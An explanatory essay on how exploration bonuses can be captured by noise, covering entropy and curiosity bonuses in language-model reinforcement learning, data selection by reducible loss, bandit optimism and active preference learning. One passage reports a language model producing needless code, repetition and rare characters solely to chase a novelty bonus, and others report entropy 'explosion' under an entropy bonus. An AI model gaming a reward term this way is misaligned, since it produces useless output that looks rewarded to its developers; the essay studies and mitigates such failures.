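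*Magistral* (2025), a report from the AI company Mistral, describes training a model with 3 billion parameters using an entropy bonus. The model's entropy falls on a dataset of maths problems despite the bonus, but "explodes" on a dataset of maths and code with the same weight on the bonus.

A rough calculation suggests one reason why a single weight may not suit every dataset. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, completely random text has an entropy of 11.9 natural units per token. Suppose that a sensible answer has 0.5, and that the bonus is $\lambda$ times the average entropy per token. Random text then earns $11.4\lambda$ more in bonus. If sensible answers earn an average task reward of 0.8, random text pays better once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.07. If the questions are harder and the average is 0.2, the threshold is only 0.018. (Training moves a model in small steps, so it may never reach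 the better-paying extreme.)

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to training on a small budget, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed in its first version and whose next two versions fell into an "entropy-explosion trap". *Scaling Up RL* (2025) calls a fixed weight on the entropy bonus "notoriously brittle" and instead switches the bonus on and off to hold entropy near a target.

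These cases are the closest observed counterpart to capture, although the model is rewarded for the randomness of its own actions, not for prediction errors. Developers can also keep entropy up without rewarding it directly. *Magistral* got better results by relaxing the limit on how far one training step can raise a token's probability, so that unlikely tokens that led to success could gain probability faster. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses entropy only to decide how strongly to reinforce a token, caps entropy's influence on that decision, and blocks the training signal that would push the model to increase entropy for its own sake.

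### Curiosity bonuses for reasoning

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, which stands for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, reward a model for answers that it finds surprising itself. For an answer of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, the bonus is the average surprisal per token,

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave to each token $o_t$. For answers of a fixed length, the expected value of $B$ is simply the model's entropy per token.

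This signal does not separate ignorance from chance. A model that chooses at random among three equally good words for "therefore" has a surprisal of $\log 3$ at that point, and so does a model that doesn't know which of three theorems to use. The protection comes from the way Dai and colleagues add the bonus to the task reward $r$:

$$r + \omega \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right).$$

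Here $\omega$ is a weight that changes during training, $\alpha$ scales the bonus and $\kappa$ sets the cap. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with $\omega = 1$ and $\kappa = 4$, the bonus can raise these rewards to at most 1.25 and −0.75, so gibberish can't score higher than a correct answer. The model receives more reward for unusual correct answers than for other correct ones, and its lowest rewards are for wrong answers it was confident about.

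Dai and colleagues tested the bonus on a 4-billion-parameter model and four sets of maths problems. They trained the model with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Weight on the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falls along a curve | 49.7% |
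| High at first, then cut abruptly | 50.6% |

The best schedule gained 2.4 points, though some of that could be chance, since two of the four sets have only 30 questions each. A constant weight produced no gain on average, and the model's entropy kept fluctuating. An ordinary novelty bonus declines by itself as the agent gains experience, but here the designers had to impose the decline through a schedule.

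A second bonus in the same paper comes closer to measuring ignorance. It trains several predictors of the final reward on different samples of the model's answers and, like an ensemble bonus, rewards the spread of their predictions. It should therefore fade even when success on a question is a matter of chance. The average spread fell during training and was larger on unfamiliar sets of questions. With PPO, another training method, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 46.6% with two predictors, 48.5% with four and 48.6% with sixteen.

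### Counting answers that never repeat

Visit counts are hard to use on text because a model hardly ever writes the same long answer twice. Dai and colleagues tried converting each answer into a short code and counting the codes, but most answers got the same or neighbouring codes, so almost none looked new. This is the opposite of the problem with static, where every frame looks new.

Zhang and colleagues use a network that counts visits in nearly the same way as random distribution distillation, with lists of random +1s and −1s as its targets. Because similar states produce similar outputs, the network can also estimate the novelty of text it was not trained on.

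Before the main training began, Zhang and colleagues looked at what the network rated as novel. They found unusual steps of reasoning and specialised mathematical terms, but also Python code and its supposed output, which was useless because the model could not run code. They therefore kept only the highest bonuses in each answer, discarded isolated spikes, and removed any bonus for needless code, meaningless repetition and rare characters, to prevent these from being "generated solely to chase the bonus". They give no figure for how often this occurred, but report that the filtering was critical to the results.

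With the filtered bonus, average accuracy on six sets of maths problems rose from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO, a newer variant. The method also improved performance at writing database queries.

Researchers have also based bonuses on many other signals. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists differences in meaning, the model's internal activations and how well the model has explored the possible final answers. Random network distillation has had mixed success. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), it did worse on coding tasks than GRPO with no bonus, though this doesn't show that noise was the cause. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), most methods of estimating uncertainty do not cleanly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in models of this size.

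### Agents that act outside their own text

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object that bonuses like the one in *CDE* measure how varied a model's output is, not what the model has learned about its environment. This matters more for an agent that runs programs or browses the web than for a maths problem, which has no environment beyond the text. For such an agent, the next observation can again be random. For example, it can run a command that prints a new random number each time, just as an agent with a remote control can keep changing the channel on a noisy TV.

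Amayuelas and colleagues describe the noisy-TV problem as a known weakness of prediction-error rewards, but give no example of a language agent affected by it. They do discuss systems that could be vulnerable, such as WorldLLM, which keeps a set of written hypotheses about how its environment works and chooses actions that should improve them. Of the rewards its designers tried, prediction error worked best, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. That ranking might change in an environment with a strong source of noise.

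AutoDiscovery instead measures a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the change. This is closer to information gain, so a result the model already treats as random should earn nothing. But a fluke in a small dataset could still change the model's belief and earn a reward.

### Choosing what to train on

A similar problem arises without any agent, when developers choose which examples to train a model on. A model seems to have the most left to learn from examples with a high *loss*, which for a language model is the surprisal of the correct text. But these examples also include misprints, wrong labels and random strings.

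Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, demonstrated the problem in image classifiers. When they corrupted some of the labels, the examples with the highest loss were overwhelmingly the corrupted ones, and choosing them for training badly damaged performance. Their alternative aims to choose the example that would most improve the model's predictions on a separate set of data. By Bayes' rule, an example helps to predict the separate data exactly as much as the separate data help to predict the example. Training on a random label therefore doesn't improve those predictions, because no other data help to predict the label.

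In practice, they train a small reference model on the separate data and use

$$\text{reducible loss} = \text{current model's loss} - \text{reference model's loss}.$$

The subtraction resembles that of an aleatoric mapping agent, except that a second model supplies the estimate of the noise. Some invented figures for text, in bits, show how it works:

| Text | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
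|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-digit number | 33.2 | 33.2 | 0 |
| Use of a grammatical rule not yet learned | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Familiar phrase | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Selecting training examples by high loss favors random numbers, while selecting by reducible loss favors grammatical rules. On a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabeled, selecting by reducible loss reached the target accuracy in one-eighteenth as many training steps as random selection, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. The reference model was right only 62% of the time, so the method does not need a very accurate one. Only two of the seven datasets were text, and both were small.

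*Rho-1* (2024) applied the idea to individual tokens in language model pretraining. It trains a reference model on high-quality text, then trains the main model only on the tokens where its loss most exceeds the reference model's. *ssToken* (2025) reports that methods of this type substantially improve on training with all the data, but calls for more practical and flexible ones. *ESLM* (2025) instead concentrates on "informative or uncertain" tokens. Without a reference loss to subtract, such a rule could presumably favour the ten-digit number too.

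Using a reference model can also cause rare facts to be treated as noise. If an obscure person's birthplace appears only once on the web, a reference model trained on other text can't predict it any better than it can predict a random number. Mindermann and colleagues want the method to skip unusual examples because such examples rarely matter at test time, but a language model that is supposed to know obscure facts needs them.

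### Questions solved half the time

Developers also choose which questions a model should practise during reinforcement learning. With GRPO, a question teaches nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because no attempt is then better than the group's average. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) therefore ranks questions by

$$p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the model's success rate, which it estimates from several attempts. The score is zero for questions the model always or never solves. It peaks at 0.25 for questions it solves half the time.

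But $p(1-p)$ is also the variance of a coin toss. Suppose the grader of a yes-or-no question tosses a coin at each attempt to decide which answer is right. Then $p$ is 1/2 whatever the model writes, and the question gets the top score of 0.25. Training still changes the model after each group of attempts, because some of them succeeded. But success doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so the changes have no consistent direction and on average teach it nothing. A software test that randomly passes any program half the time would have the same effect.

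Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions are coin tosses, the model is halfway to learning another 100, and it always or never solves the rest. If a developer selects the 150 questions with the highest scores, a third of the training goes to coin tosses, which make up 5% of the pool. Once the model has mastered the other 100, the coin tosses may be the only questions left with a score above zero.

A question whose answer is random but fixed, such as how a particular coin landed last year, is a milder trap. With enough practice the model can memorise the answer, and the score then falls to zero, though the model has learned only a useless fact. The score is also zero for a model that always says "yes", because it gets each question either always right or always wrong.

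These examples are hypothetical, but the theory behind the score does not rule them out. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* notes that little earlier work examines training on questions with scores above zero. One result shows that questions with the highest scores bring the greatest expected improvement, but only in a very simplified setting with strong assumptions.

Developers could instead favour questions on which the model's success rate is rising, as a learning-progress bonus would. Measuring this takes many more attempts, because chance can look like progress, as it did for the people who guessed what the random monsters ate. With eight attempts per estimate, two estimates of the success rate at guessing a coin toss typically differ by about 25 percentage points.

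## Optimism about rewards that are themselves noisy

An agent can also explore because it does not yet know how much reward an option gives. The usual method is *optimism*, in which the agent values an option above its estimated average reward while the true average is uncertain. If an optimistic agent measures its uncertainty correctly and can keep all its data, noisy rewards only delay it, but other agents can keep choosing the noisy option forever.

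### How long noise delays an optimist

Imagine a row of slot machines, each with its own average payout, which the agent can learn only by playing. Researchers call this a *bandit problem* and each machine an *arm*. Under the *upper-confidence rule*, the agent plays the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{x} + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the arm's average payout so far, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its payouts, $n$ is the number of times the agent has played it and $T$ is the total number of rounds. The second term is a visit-count bonus scaled to the noise, so it shrinks as $n$ grows.

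Suppose one arm is worse than the best by $\Delta$, and the agent already knows the best arm's average. It stops playing the worse arm once the second term falls below $\Delta$, which takes about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2 \ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

plays. For 10,000 rounds and $\Delta = 1$, that is about 18 plays if $\sigma = 1$ and about 1,840 if $\sigma = 10$. Ten times as much noise makes the delay a hundred times longer. But the number of plays grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Over a million rounds, the noisier arm gets about 2,760 plays, so its share of the agent's time falls from 18% to 0.3%.

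The agent also needs the right value of $\sigma$. If it assumes $\sigma = 1$ when the true value is 10, its bonus falls to 1 after 18 plays of an arm, but its estimate of that arm's average payout is still typically off by 2.4. It may then abandon the best arm after a run of low payouts. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) finds that algorithms tuned to a stated noise level are highly fragile if the true noise is larger or if successive payouts are correlated.

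### Static that pays nothing

An optimist soon ignores a television that shows static and gives no reward, because every press pays exactly zero. The same should hold for any bonus that depends on *value*, the expected discounted return. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024), in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, train one network to estimate values and another to seek out the first network's errors. The error for one step is

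$$\left| r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a) \right|,$$

where $Q(s, a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. If every picture on the television leads to the same future reward, the agent can learn $Q$ exactly and the error falls to zero, although the next picture is as unpredictable as ever. As Griesbach and D'Eramo note, a noisy television is a problem for this method only if it affects the return.

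Now suppose each press wins or loses 1 at random. A press is worth nothing on average, but it always produces an error of 1. An upper-confidence agent would eventually stop pressing the button, but an agent that seeks value errors would continue. Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge this, and add that their method does not yet suit most environments with randomness. For one test, they replaced the random terrain under a lunar lander with flat ground because the agent couldn't see all of it.

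None of their tests included a television, so only the argument supports the claim that static is harmless. A neural network also has to learn that the pictures don't affect the return, and until it does, new pictures could keep producing errors.

### Return variance mistaken for ignorance

The upper-confidence rule divides the standard deviation of an arm's payouts by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the arm has been pulled. Without that division, the bonus would measure only how noisy the arm is, and the agent could keep pulling a noisy arm indefinitely rather than only for a while.

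This mistake is easy to make in *distributional reinforcement learning*, where the agent learns the whole probability distribution of its return instead of only the average. It might learn quantiles, such as the levels that the return exceeds 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Their spread looks like a measure of uncertainty. Early in training it partly reflects the agent's ignorance, because the quantiles are still wrong, but later it reflects only the randomness of the return.

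Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the failure on a ten-armed bandit in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019). They draw each arm's average payout from a standard normal distribution. The best arm's payouts have a standard deviation of 1, and those of the other nine have a standard deviation of 5. The agent plays the arm for which the estimated average plus $c$ times the estimated standard deviation is highest.

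With enough data, the bonus settles at $c$ for the best arm and $5c$ for the others. The agent therefore chooses the best arm only if its mean reward exceeds the runner-up's by more than $4c$. In a set like this, the gap averages about 0.5, so an agent with $c = 1$ almost always ends up on the second-best arm, and more data does not correct the error.

Their remedy is to make the multiplier fade with the number of steps $t$ that the agent has taken:

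$$c_t = c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{t}}.$$

In their Atari tests, $c$ was 50, so the multiplier fell from about 1.5 after 10,000 steps to 0.06 after ten million, when training ended. They also measured only the upper half of the distribution, because optimism concerns how good an outcome might be. Over 49 games, the agent's cumulative reward was on average 483% higher than that of a distributional agent that explored by occasionally acting at random. A few games can dominate this average, and the gain in Venture was especially large. The agent did much worse in Venture with a constant multiplier, but Mavrin and colleagues report that comparison only for this game.

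The schedule reduces the effect of noise over time without identifying which options are noisy. It depends on how long the agent has been training, not on how often it has tried a particular option. After 10,000 rounds, an arm played only ten times gets about one thirty-second of the bonus it would get if the formula used that arm's own count. For the same reason, a room the agent first enters late in training gets almost no bonus. Noisy options still get a larger bonus than quiet ones throughout training.

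*Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the fading multiplier and reports better exploration with a more accurate estimate of the variance. By contrast, Cho, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfall of Optimism*, warn that optimism based on estimated variance can bias the data an agent collects, and they vary the agent's attitude to risk at random instead. An agent that always adds the spread of its returns to their average favours risky actions even when it has nothing left to learn. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) also distinguishes a preference for risky returns from exploration that aims to reduce ignorance.

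### Comparing two networks

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate ignorance from chance by training two networks, A and B, which each produce a list of quantiles $y_i$:

$$\text{ignorance} = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } (y_i^A - y_i^B)^2, \qquad \text{chance} = \mathrm{cov}(y^A, y^B).$$

Suppose a bet pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and each network lists just two quantiles. After enough data, both networks list 0 and 10. The estimated ignorance is 0 and the estimated chance is 25, the true variance. In an unfamiliar state, network A might list 2 and 2 while network B lists 8 and 8, which gives 18 for ignorance and 0 for chance. The spread of a single list is partly arbitrary in such a state, and two networks are unlikely to share it.

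Clements and colleagues tried this in a small grid beside a cliff. The path along the edge returned 4.8 on average, but the wind sometimes blew the agent off. A safer path always returned 4. Two agents had the same aversion to noisy returns, but one measured noise by the spread of one network's list and the other used the covariance. The first agent overestimated the noise, took longer to settle on the safe path, and fell more often than the second.

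In five simplified Atari games, an agent that used the ignorance estimate to guide its exploration also did better than three standard agents. Clements and colleagues did not test whether the agent could resist a deliberately noisy option. Like any ensemble, the method cannot detect errors that its networks share.

### Rewards that change

A correct upper-confidence agent escapes noise by accumulating data. But if the average payouts can change, old data become misleading and the agent has to discard some. One version of the upper-confidence rule uses only a *sliding window* of the latest rounds. According to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), this version did much better than the plain rule on the changing problems researchers had tested.

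But $n$ can now never exceed the length of the window, so the bonus can't shrink to zero. Suppose the window is 1,000 rounds long and a noisy arm with $\sigma = 10$ pays 1 less on average than a steady arm whose payout the agent knows exactly. Even if the agent has spent the whole window on the noisy arm, the bonus is still

$$10\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 1000}{1000}} \approx 1.18,$$

which is more than the arm's shortfall of 1. The agent therefore plays the noisy arm for ever. With $\sigma = 1$, it would spend only about 14 rounds in every 1,000 there.

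A window of 10,000 rounds would cut the noisy arm's share to about 18%, but the agent would be slower to notice a real change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no window length avoids this conflict. Even if the payouts change at most once, the agent's *regret* (the reward it misses by not always choosing the best option) grows faster with the number of rounds under every window length than it would under the best possible algorithm.

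Keeping all the data also has a drawback. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that if a policy's regret grows only as $\ln T$ when payouts are fixed, it must grow at least as fast as $T/\ln T$ when they change abruptly. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, that means regret of about 9 with fixed payouts and at least about 1,090 with abrupt changes.

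### Models that cannot fit the rewards

Even without noise, an optimist can also settle permanently on the wrong option because its model is too simple. Suppose a machine pays 0 at zero speed, 1 at half speed and 0.4 at full speed, and the agent assumes the payout changes in a straight line with speed. A straight line is highest at one end, and the uncertainty around a fitted line is also greatest at an end. The agent therefore never has a reason to prefer half speed, and it earns at least 0.6 less than it could in every round.

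*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any algorithm with the best possible guarantee on linear problems fails in this way on some nonlinear problem, where its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Some wrong models do less harm. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies problems on which a standard linear algorithm keeps its usual guarantee because its estimates, though wrong, still single out the best option. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that are accurate near the best option but may be badly wrong about poor ones.

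### Rewards the agent never sees

An optimistic agent moves on from an option after seeing that its reward is lower than expected, so optimism fails if the agent never sees the reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent's starting point and a large coin at the far end. The agent always receives the reward for a coin it collects, but it sees that reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty.

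An optimistic agent initially assigns both coins the same value. It goes to the small coin because that coin is closer. It doesn't observe the reward there, so it has no reason to lower its estimate and returns to the same coin every time. It never pushes the button because it estimates that doing so would only reduce its reward.

In tests on several small grid worlds, hiding half of the non-zero rewards at random made optimistic agents settle on poor policies. Parisi and colleagues designed an agent that regularly goes to try whichever action it has tried least often, regardless of the reward it expects there, and does this less often as it gains experience. It was the only agent to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs across all the tests.

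These worlds had few distinct states, so visits were easy to count. Static could still capture this agent, as it does others that count visits. The method also can't help when rewards are impossible to observe. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the best guarantee an agent can have in that case.

### Weighing regret against information

The optimist won't give up reward to press the button because it chooses options by how good they might be, not by how much it would learn from them. For the same reason, it doesn't prefer quiet options to noisy ones. Kirschner and Krause (2018) show this in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* by pairing each option with a noisier one that has the same average reward. Neither the upper-confidence rule nor *Thompson sampling* favors the quieter option, although the agent learns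 more from each play of it. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible set of averages at random and picks the option with the highest average.

*Information-directed sampling* weighs the reward an agent expects to lose against the information it expects to gain. The agent picks the option with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\hat{\Delta}^2}{I}, \qquad I = \ln\left(1 + \frac{u^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

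Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is a cautious estimate of the regret from choosing the option, $u$ is the agent's uncertainty about the option's average, and $\sigma$ is again the noise in the option's payouts. If $u$ is 1 for both twins, the information gain $I$ is 1.61 for the quiet twin ($\sigma = 0.5$) and 0.22 for the noisy twin ($\sigma = 2$). The ratio is about one-seventh as large for the quiet twin, so the agent picks it. The agent would need 16 times as many payouts from the noisy twin to estimate its average equally well.

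The agent may also choose an option that it knows to be inferior. For example, it prefers an option with an estimated regret of 2 and a gain of 1 to one with a regret of 1 and a gain of 0.1, because the ratio of squared regret to gain is 4 for the first and 10 for the second.

Kirschner and Krause tested the method on 30 options whose noise levels differed by up to a factor of ten. The most successful versions replaced $I$ with the information an option gives about the currently most promising one. Over 500 runs, they had less regret than the upper-confidence rule and Thompson sampling, even when those methods gave noisier payouts less weight in their estimates. When the noise levels were closer together, Thompson sampling with this weighting did about as well as its information-directed counterpart. When all options were equally noisy, the version that used $I$ itself explored too much.

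In all these tests the agent knew the noise level of every option in advance. Kirschner and Krause also point out that giving a poor option very little noise could spoil the results, since $I$ grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to 55 Atari games, where the agent has to estimate everything itself. It takes $u$ from the disagreement among ten value estimates and $\sigma$ from a learned distribution of returns. These are the scores as percentages of human performance:

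| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with a form of Thompson sampling | 553% | 139% |
| Information-directed, constant noise | 757% | 187% |
| Information-directed, estimated noise | 1,058% | 253% |

The two information-directed agents learn their representation of the game in the same way, so the gap between them is good evidence that the noise estimate improved the choice of actions. It is weaker evidence about the noisy-TV problem, because the games had little randomness beyond a random number of idle moves at the start. Most of the variation in returns presumably came from what the screen did not show and from the agent's own changing behaviour.

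Nikolov and colleagues also set a minimum for the noise estimate to keep the agent from fixating on actions that seemed to have no noise, though removing the minimum changed the mean score by only 23%. A more serious objection, from Clements and colleagues, is that the spread of the learned returns also reflects the agent's ignorance, so the agent may avoid an option only because it has barely tried it.

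## Choosing questions for people whose answers are noisy

The environment gives no reward for driving considerately or writing a helpful reply, so a system has to learn the value of such behaviour another way. A *value learner* starts out uncertain about what it should pursue and learns this from people, often by showing someone two behaviours and asking which is better. It has to choose what to ask, and it faces a version of the noisy-TV problem because an answer it can't predict may teach it a great deal or nothing.

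### From comparisons to a reward

The system learns a *reward model*, usually a neural network, that scores whatever the person compares, such as two clips of a robot or two replies from a chatbot. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose noisily but tend to favour the option with more reward. If the two options have total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the person prefers the first with probability

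$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

The predicted probability that the person prefers the first option is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the first is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives the person's answers a high probability. The agent then learns its behaviour from the model's scores.

People have limited time to answer questions, and a choice between two options carries at most 1 bit of information. A set of 1,000 clips forms 499,500 possible pairs, of which a person might compare a few dozen.

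### Two questions that look the same

Suppose a delivery robot's owner wants either fast trips or smooth ones, and the robot considers both equally likely. It can ask one of two questions. Question A compares a fast, jolting trip with a slow, smooth one, and the owner's answer matches their true preference 95% of the time. Question B compares two trips that nobody could tell apart, so the owner picks at random.

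Either answer to either question has a probability of 1/2. The difference appears only when the robot asks how uncertain the answer would be if it already knew the owner's preference:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the preference were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A robot that asks the question whose answer is least predictable therefore has no reason to prefer A. After one answer to A, it prefers B, because it now gives one hypothesis a probability of 95% and can predict the next answer to A with about 90% confidence. The entropy of that answer falls to 0.45 bits, while the entropy of the answer to B stays at 1 bit however often the robot asks. The robot will keep asking its owner to choose between identical trips, just as an agent with a remote control keeps changing the channel.

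### Volume removal against information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that *volume removal*, a popular method in robotics, had this flaw. The method multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the person's answer under that hypothesis. It then picks the question expected to remove the most total probability.

Both of the robot's questions remove half of the total probability. With A, the two hypotheses go from 0.5 each to 0.475 and 0.025. With B, they go to 0.25 each. After the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, they are 95% and 5% for A but 50% each for B. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible volume-removal score. They think the method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stopped at a different one.

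Options that are merely similar can also cause trouble. If a robot's estimate of the ideal speed for its arm ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal might lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but few people could tell the two speeds apart.

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. They compared the methods on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets. The simulated users followed the logistic model, so they sometimes gave wrong answers. The robot learned the reward faster with information gain in all four tasks. Users also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, though only slightly fewer than with random questions.

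They then tested 15 people on two of the simulated tasks and 12 people with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. The groups were small, and the researchers first asked everyone to rank what mattered to them so that their answers would be consistent. Ordinary users might answer less consistently.

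The advantage also appears with neural networks and deliberately wrong answers. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 robot-control tasks. The system could ask 60 questions, and about 5–10% of the simulated answers were wrong. Information gain was the only rule for choosing questions that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. Entropy and disagreement between models each did worse than random choice with at least one method.

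Those methods only estimate uncertainty, so a failure might come from a poor estimate rather than a poor rule. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) rules out poor estimates by using an image classification experiment where the researchers could calculate uncertainty exactly. Labelling the images with the most reducible uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as labelling those with the highest entropy.

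### When the system misjudges the noise

Information gain protects a system only if its model of the person is roughly right, a limitation Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If the delivery robot wrongly believes its owner can tell the two trips in question B apart and will answer correctly 95% of the time, B will seem to offer 0.71 bits.

The first answer makes the robot 95% sure of one hypothesis. If the next answer contradicts the first, the robot returns to 50% and B again seems to offer 0.71 bits of information. The robot can go back and forth many times without learning anything, and it may be confident for no good reason when it stops.

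People also get tired of answering questions, so Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty and let the robot stop once no remaining question offers more information than its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the robot would ask question A twice, since a second answer would yield another 0.17 bits if the owner's errors were independent. It would never ask question B if it modelled the owner correctly.

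### Asking only what affects the decision

A question can have a large information gain and still be useless for the task. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that has only four moves to collect food and does not know which foods a person likes. The two routes that might be best both pass the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which are on different routes.

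Their method draws several plausible reward functions from the current posterior and finds a good policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in return, $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$, is most uncertain, then chooses the question whose answer should reduce that uncertainty the most.

In two tasks, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The system could ask for ratings of 20 short clips. These are the average shortfalls in return compared with a policy trained on the true reward:

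| How the system chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information gain about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward did no better than random choice here because it spread the questions along the entire corridor. The new method, however, took about 40 hours per run instead of two or three.

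On standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons, the new method learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions in a few tasks. Lindner and colleagues also tried volume removal and found that it often got stuck. A program answered all the questions in these tests, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method works with people who answer inconsistently.

### A bonus for disagreement about the reward

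The system can only ask about behaviour it has seen, so it may also need to explore to find good questions. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) trains three reward models on the same answers and gives the agent a bonus equal to the standard deviation of their scores. This works like a bonus for ensemble disagreement about the next observation, except that the models predict what people want.

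The bonus usually helped in simulated tasks with a robot arm. With 5,000 answers, it raised the success rate from 94% to 99% for opening a drawer and from 66% to 80% for unlocking a door. With a different learning algorithm and 20,000 answers, it raised the success rate from 46% to 64% for pressing a button. The agent also learned faster than agents with bonuses for prediction error, for disagreement about the next observation or for visiting varied states. But each result is an average of five runs, and success rates in the door task varied by about 40 percentage points between runs.

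The answers in these tests contained no noise, because a scripted teacher compared the clips by their true reward and never made a mistake. If people had answered at random about some clips, the models should eventually all have predicted equal rewards for those clips. When two clips are truly tied, an estimate of their reward difference from $n$ answers is typically off by about $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.2 after 100 answers.

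Unlike disagreement about the next observation, this bonus does not shrink as the agent observes more. Watching a television makes an ensemble's forecasts of it converge, but does not reveal how much people value what is on the screen. The reward models change only when someone answers more questions, so between rounds of questions the agent can return to the same place for the same bonus. After the last round, the disagreement stops shrinking. Liang and colleagues limit this problem by reducing the bonus's weight over time.

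*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) resets members of its ensemble because they otherwise become too similar, which shrinks the bonus for disagreement. Resetting could also revive disagreement about comparisons that more answers cannot settle. *UBP2* (2026) tries to use only the reducible part of the reward model's uncertainty, but it does not separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty in its models of the environment.

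### Comparisons for training language models

Developers of language models face the same choice on a larger scale. *CoAct* (2026) uses several rules by Muldrew and others for comparison. One picks the pairs of replies for which the predicted preference is least certain, so it could favour question B. Another picks the prompts to which the model's replies are most random.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that starts with the most random replies and then picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. They used it with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Across models with up to 7 billion parameters, the rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. It seemed to prevent occasional collapses in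 the general abilities of one small model. The study tested only this one rule, and only automated judges compared the replies.

The result is unsurprising if the randomness of a model's replies carries little information about what people prefer. For example, a model may have many equally good ways to begin a letter, and it would learn almost nothing from asking people to compare them.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared more rules, with replies from 30 language models and another language model as the judge. They used each set of comparisons to train a chatbot with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement in average benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

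| Pair chosen for comparison | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A plausible best reply and a plausible worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |

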